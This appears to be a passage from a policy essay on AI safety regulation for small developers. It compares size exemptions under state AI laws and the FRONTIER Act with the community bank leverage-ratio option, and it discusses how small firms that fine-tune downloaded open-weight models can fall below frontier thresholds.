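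Compliance costs make mergers more likely, because a start-up that joins a company with an existing compliance programme can share its specialists, evaluators and secure computers. If every developer had to run a full programme, a start-up with revenue of $20 million could save several million dollars a year by selling itself to a larger rival. An exemption removes that incentive, and tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act replace one large cost increase with two smaller ones.

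Legislators could also keep the duties for small developers and spread the cost across the industry. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. If testing cost $500,000 for each of ten small developers, companies with combined revenue of $100 billion could cover the total with a 0.005% levy. Small firms would then be tested without having to bear the full cost themselves or merge.

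### A simple option for small AI developers

To skip the risk-weighted rules, an American community bank must not only have less than $10 billion of assets but also meet a higher leverage ratio than other banks and limit its trading and off-balance-sheet business, such as promises to lend. In November 2025 regulators proposed to cut the required ratio from 9% to 8%, the lowest that Congress allows.

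A bank with total exposures of $1 billion and risk-weighted assets of $600 million needs about $50 million of core capital to count as well capitalised under the ordinary, detailed rules. Under the simpler rule, which requires core capital of 8% of total exposures, it needs $80 million. The bank therefore holds about $30 million more capital in exchange for a simpler rule, and it has to return to the detailed rules if its ratio stays too low for too long.

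The state AI laws simplify compliance for small developers without requiring anything in return. A rule closer to the community bank option would let a small developer skip the safety framework and most of the testing if it accepted a few fixed limits, which might be stricter than its model needs.

| Community bank option | Possible version for a small AI developer |
|---|---|
| Less than $10 billion of assets | Less than $100 million a year spent on AI research |
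| Little trading or off-balance-sheet business | No training aimed at pathogen design or cyberattacks |
| A higher leverage ratio | Weights kept on secured servers, identified customers, a standard filter and the ability to shut the model down within an hour |
| Return to the detailed rules if the ratio falls too low | A full assessment if the model passes any one of a few standard tests for catastrophic abilities |

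A public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the standard tests, so the developer would not have to hire specialists in each danger. If the whole package cost $300,000 a year, a firm with $20 million in revenue would spend 1.5% of it on the package, compared with 25% on the full programme. The tests could also cover the biotechnology start-up that met none of the six triggers in the earlier example.

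These limits would not absorb losses as a bank's extra capital does. The shutdown rule would also exclude the many small developers that publish their models' weights as a cheap way to attract users. They would need a different arrangement, such as passing the public tests before release.

### Whether a small developer's model is less dangerous

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that start-ups and smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models". This is true of companies that train a model from scratch, but a small company can also download one. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), used benchmark scores to estimate that the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one was about six months behind.

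Benchmarks may make downloadable models look better than they are, and how far these models lag behind the leading ones differs by ability. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating for cyberattacks, at the start of September 2026. If the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar skills in March or April 2027.

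Suppose a firm of 30 people downloads a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses another 10²⁴ to make it better at finding software flaws. The total is below 10²⁶, so the state laws would not treat the result as a frontier model, and it would also fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The firm added far less than a third of the original compute, so the EU would not normally treat the firm as the model's provider. The financial test in Anthropic's framework would also exempt the firm. A firm could therefore offer a model a few months behind the frontier without any of the duties meant for frontier developers.

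Small size is therefore poor evidence of safety. But removing the exemption for this firm would achieve little, because a criminal could download and modify the same weights without registering with anyone. The duty would do more good if the original developer had to meet it before publishing the weights. A size exemption is most dangerous when it covers a small developer about to publish a highly capable model of its own. That developer should have to pass the public tests whatever its revenue.
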